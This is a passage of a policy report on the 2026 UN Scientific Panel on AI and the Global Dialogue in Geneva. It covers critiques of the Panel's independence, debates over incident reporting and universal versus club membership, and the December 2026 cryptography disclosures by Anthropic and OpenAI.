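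The United Nations says that members must disclose their interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the findings need no UN approval. Members have also promised not to accept instructions from any government. These safeguards address concerns about independence from states fairly well. Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether governments could filter the findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but the resolution gives governments no such power. The safeguards are much weaker on industry influence, because readers cannot judge interests that members have disclosed only in private.

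Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of downplaying disagreement. This criticism is too sweeping for the chapter on the economy, where the members presented forecasts ranging from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. They also contrasted a fall of roughly 15% in relative employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark. The criticism fits the passages on loss of control better, because the members gave little space there to researchers who doubt the danger.

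Another objection was that the Panel warned against relying on developers' evidence and then relied on it. The Panel's account of Mythos does depend heavily on Anthropic, but Epoch AI, a research group that does not build frontier models, supplied many of the benchmark figures.

A more serious allegation followed in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story. An acknowledged conflict can be anything from a properly declared interest to a breach of the rules, and neither would show that a donor had changed a finding. Still, the allegation strengthens the case for publishing declarations of interest.

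### A definition without developers

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people have "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in its AI Act. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention objectives or designers. Salvaggio traces this wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk and argues that it draws attention to what AI does and away from the companies that make it do so.

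The omission affects the definition more than the rest of the report. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the members wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. They added that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. At the launch, two weeks before the article appeared, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

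The wording could still cause problems if governments copied it into law without saying who is responsible for a system. A law on incident reporting has to name who must report, however it defines AI. The EU places this duty on providers.

### Science, politics and the missing rules

Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, raised a more basic problem three weeks before the report came out. A scientific panel needs to be independent enough of governments to be credible while working closely enough with them to be useful. On the climate panel, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six to seven years. Governments have no comparable role in the AI Panel, which reports every year.

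According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed it. Governments could not agree on detailed principles either, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the rules of procedure to the Panel's leadership. Bengio defends the separation as a way to protect the science, since the Panel presents evidence and governments decide what to do with it at the Dialogue. That is a reason for governments not to edit the findings, but not for the Panel to keep its working methods to itself. Oweke had said the Panel must be open about those methods to be politically legitimate.

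The International AI Safety Report is a precedent. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures more than three months before the interim report appeared. One principle is that the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security.

Rules will matter even more for the thematic briefs, which Oweke expects to receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel reads its mandate as allowing briefs in addition to the annual report, so it could respond to a new danger between Dialogues. Its planned subjects include the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The Panel appears not to have published any briefs or operating procedures by early December 2026. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent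 International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

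## The first Global Dialogue and the dispute over universal membership, 2026

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which draws on the co-chairs' summary, reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. These probably include people who registered but did not attend, since in his closing speech Tammsaar gave 4,200 as the number of registered participants, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences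 and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the last afternoon.

### Capacity or safety

The co-chairs had spent six months consulting governments and others, and received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, computers and institutions that a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

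Many ministers in Geneva made much the same points that their governments had made in writing. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister complained that countries like his lack the scale of richer ones but have to meet the same standards.

The two priorities are more closely related than the ranking suggests. A government that has nobody able to test a model has to take the developer's word that it is safe, and can do little with a warning that it isn't. Pakistan's delegate made this point in the session on safety: "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." eTrade for all's account of the meeting lists incident reporting, evaluating AI systems and setting standards for buying them among the things developing countries need help with.

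The co-chairs had grouped the resolution's seven themes into four: AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" they named afterwards. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN, with its universal membership, is a useful place to meet.

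Few delegations would object to any of that. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate its wording.

### Calls for incident reporting

Governments had left incident sharing out of resolution 79/325, but several speakers raised it in the three-hour session on safety. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript, records an adviser from the United Arab Emirates saying that various monitors track AI failures independently and voluntarily and do not recognise one another's work. She added that if a system fails in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will hear of it before the same thing happens to them.

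Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, proposed that countries work on shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue. Definitions are a sensible starting point because governments do not yet agree on what to report. Even within the United States, California and New York have had to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

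Latvia came closest to sharing an incident. Its delegate said that developers gathering training data for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network that was infiltrating AI models around the world. Latvia had "no channel to warn others". It wanted countries to make their incident reporting compatible and to include corrupted data in it. The delegate did not name the network or the affected models, so a regulator listening would have learned that the problem exists but not how to look for it.

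A few speakers proposed specific procedures. A Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, suggested that countries collect evidence from AI systems in use, in a common format. A trusted organisation would then combine the countries' findings and protect confidential details. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, wanted reports to record who had been harmed so that someone could later remedy the harm. An Indian research centre proposed a reporting framework that people at the grassroots could use, with defined responsibilities for the institutions involved. A stand-in read it out because the colleague due to present it could not get a visa in time.

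Nobody in the session suggested which UN office might receive reports, how soon after an incident it should receive them, or what would persuade a company to send one. Bogantes did tell the closing plenary that incident reporting could help countries learn from failures and prevent repeated harm. The EU went slightly further in its written statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which says recent developments in frontier AI have highlighted the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". That sentence is missing from the transcript of the speech, so the EU's representative may have skipped it to save time.

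### The American objection

The United States had opposed this approach from the start. When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, a State Department spokesperson said Washington supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI in line with their shared values. It would argue in international bodies for approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

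In February 2026, the US forced a vote on the Panel's members and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative told the General Assembly that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

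According to the United Nations' summary, the replies that day did not address the legal question of what the UN may do. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated its call for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. It added that well-governed AI could improve public services and speed up progress on the UN's development goals. Cyprus, for the EU and 15 other countries, welcomed the Panel and urged its members to protect their independence. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, answered the American argument most directly, saying that AI makes countries depend on one another and so requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

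Neither body can regulate anything, so the charge of overreach is weak as a description of them. It is more reasonable as a worry about where they might lead, and a government that doesn't want a global AI treaty has some reason to object early. In Geneva, Austria said that voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding framework. Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations alongside ethical standards, and Bahrain reported that it was leading exploratory work on a global AI treaty.

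The Americans still came to Geneva. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, told the other delegations that industry, unlike governments, knows the state and direction of AI. She called voluntary cooperation between industry and governments "the only AI security approach agile enough to meet challenges as they arise". She hoped the spread of American AI would be an occasion for bilateral diplomacy.

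### Everyone, or a chosen few

Supporters of a universal forum point out that AI failures cross borders. A speaker from Concordia AI told the safety session that a faulty AI agent in one country can disrupt supply chains or shared infrastructure in another. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it is unfair that most countries share the risks of the most capable models but cannot assess them and have no real say in governing them. The 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives in 2024 were in this position.

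Pakistan's delegate objected that a small number of states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI, partly through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. As a result, the delegate argued, powerful countries export standards instead of sharing them. Pakistan therefore wants safety norms negotiated at the UN. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said the organisation's unmatched advantage was "the legitimacy of its universality".

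Rivals also need somewhere to meet. The United States and Russia both spoke on the second afternoon in Geneva, and Russia complained that the makers of models and chips sometimes restrict access to them. But both governments gave prepared speeches to a full hall, under a time limit that cut off the American speaker mid-sentence. Any real exchange between them would have had to take place outside the session.

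A smaller group can act faster. Tallinn, who wants the UN to build international cooperation on AI, conceded that yearly governance is a problem when AI developments already come quarterly and will soon come monthly. Members of a small group can also trust one another with more sensitive information. Lithuania's delegate told the safety session that the country faces persistent cyber threats and hybrid attacks. A government in that position would not use a meeting open to every state to disclose a weakness it had yet to fix.

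Few countries have much to report about the most advanced models. Bogantes cited figures for 2025 in which institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States and China therefore produced almost nine in ten. This strengthens the case for a small group, but not for the like-minded one that Washington prefers, because a group of American allies would exclude China, which produced about a third of the models.

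Shared values do not guarantee access either. At a private discussion in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants noted that many countries in a US-led technology group wanted reassurance that they could keep using the leading US models. The US government had held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5.

### What the rival groups pass on

The existing groups differ more in what their members tell each other than the argument about membership would suggest.

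| Arrangement | Who belongs | What information it moves |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 came | Public statements and the Panel's summary of research |
| Hiroshima AI Process (G7, with reporting through the OECD) | Begun by the G7; about 70 countries and regions endorse its principles | Companies' own accounts of how they manage risk |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Governments with AI safety or security institutes; the UK chairs | Testing methods and the results of joint tests |
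| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Supply-chain information, including a planned system for tracing shipments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement, led by China | No clear commitments yet |
| US–China incident channel | Two countries | AI incidents, in principle |

The Hiroshima process has the widest reach of the groups outside the UN. Companies that join it agree to a voluntary code of conduct and report on how they assess and reduce risks. France told the safety session that 56 companies had signed up. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, alongside efforts to widen use of the OECD's method for classifying incidents. Leaders discussed incident sharing at their June summit in Évian, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The companies' reports on their safety procedures can help a government choose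 a supplier, but they will not alert anyone to recent failures.

The network of safety institutes was recently renamed, and several speakers in Geneva still called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members produce technical evidence together. In one exercise, they tested language models with a common method, each country taking different languages, and compared the results. This gave them better evidence than any of them could have gathered alone, which is also the best argument for admitting more countries. Germany said in Geneva that it would set up its own institute and connect it to international networks.

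Pax Silica, which the US launched in December 2025, covers the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. Its planned tracing system begins as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, promises to help countries build their own AI. Participants in the July discussion described it as more about appearances, with no Western members and few African ones. Some feared that the two groups together would make AI governance look like a choice between Washington and Beijing.

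Only the US-China channel exists specifically for incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios (September 2026) reported that the US had announced it together with a regular bilateral dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Participants in the July discussion had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. The channel is a step of that kind. Its value depends on whether either side would admit a serious failure to its main competitor, and the announcement is not evidence that either would.

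A small membership therefore does not guarantee candour. Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation both select their members, but neither has an evident way of passing on incident reports. The most sensitive information goes from a company to its own government. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The order also directs the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI might find or exploit. The US government decides how much of this information to share with its allies.

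### The UN as coordinator

Many people in Geneva wanted to keep the overlapping institutions and have the UN connect them, rather than have a single world body or closed clubs. López said at the close that the Dialogue's task was to connect existing efforts, not replace them. France wanted governments to draw on the work of the OECD, the UN's telecommunications agency and the AI summits, and UN organisations to help write and spread common safety standards. Australia warned against creating frameworks from scratch. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to that of the "conductor of an orchestra".

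Some countries already belong to several of these groups, which makes the idea more practical. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit in June and co-chaired the Dialogue in July. Costa Rica, which helped negotiate the resolution that established the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at the same summit, as did Germany and the EU. These members could bring a testing method or a definition of "incident" from one group to another without needing permission.

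Some proposals would give the UN a larger role. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a UN-anchored roadmap that would set the Dialogue's priorities and the order in which to tackle them.

However, the UN has no authority to make the G7, the safety institutes or the two powers follow its lead. Its own bodies also struggle to coordinate with each other. A UNESCO official said on the closing afternoon that UN bodies were running 623 projects to build countries' AI capacity, and that only 87 of them involved more than one body. Coordination is also limited to information that somebody has already released. The UN could help a country find the G7's company reports or the institutes' test results, but it cannot pass on information about an incident that the members of those groups have not shared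 with each other.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic and OpenAI (December 2026) announced on 5 December that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and did not publicly name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

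The US government briefed Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

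A universal forum could not have done the confidential part of this work. Telling 193 governments how to attack encryption in current use would have given the method to all their intelligence services, and probably to criminals soon afterwards. The Dialogue had no meeting until May 2027 and nobody to receive a report before then. Its limit to civilian AI would also have raised awkward questions, since armies and banks can rely on the same algorithms. The Advisory Body's original plan for incident sharing would not have covered the case either, because no state's agencies had yet struggled to respond to an incident.

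It is less clear that every government needed an earlier warning. The public statement reached all of them at once, and they do not need to know the method to follow the practical advice, which is to switch to the newer standards sooner. A UN notice on the same day would have added little.

A forum of all states could have added more in the weeks that followed. A country with few cryptographers has to work out which of its payment systems, identity cards and government networks use older algorithms, and which to replace first. Governments further along could explain how they are doing this, and donors could pay for some of the work. Such help would be a form of capacity-building, which governments ranked first, and it would also address a safety problem.

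Independent confirmation is harder. Governments that trust Washington and London can rely on the British agency's check, but those that trust neither have only the word of the companies and two close allies. The Panel could not provide it because it has no right to see the method and no confidentiality rule under which the companies might show it.

Uninvited governments also have reason to be suspicious. Until everyone adopts the newer standards, a state that knows the method might be able to read other states' messages. Nothing in the two reports suggests that the US or Britain has done so, but the uninvited governments cannot check. In a universal forum, they could at least ask the US publicly which governments it had briefed, and when.
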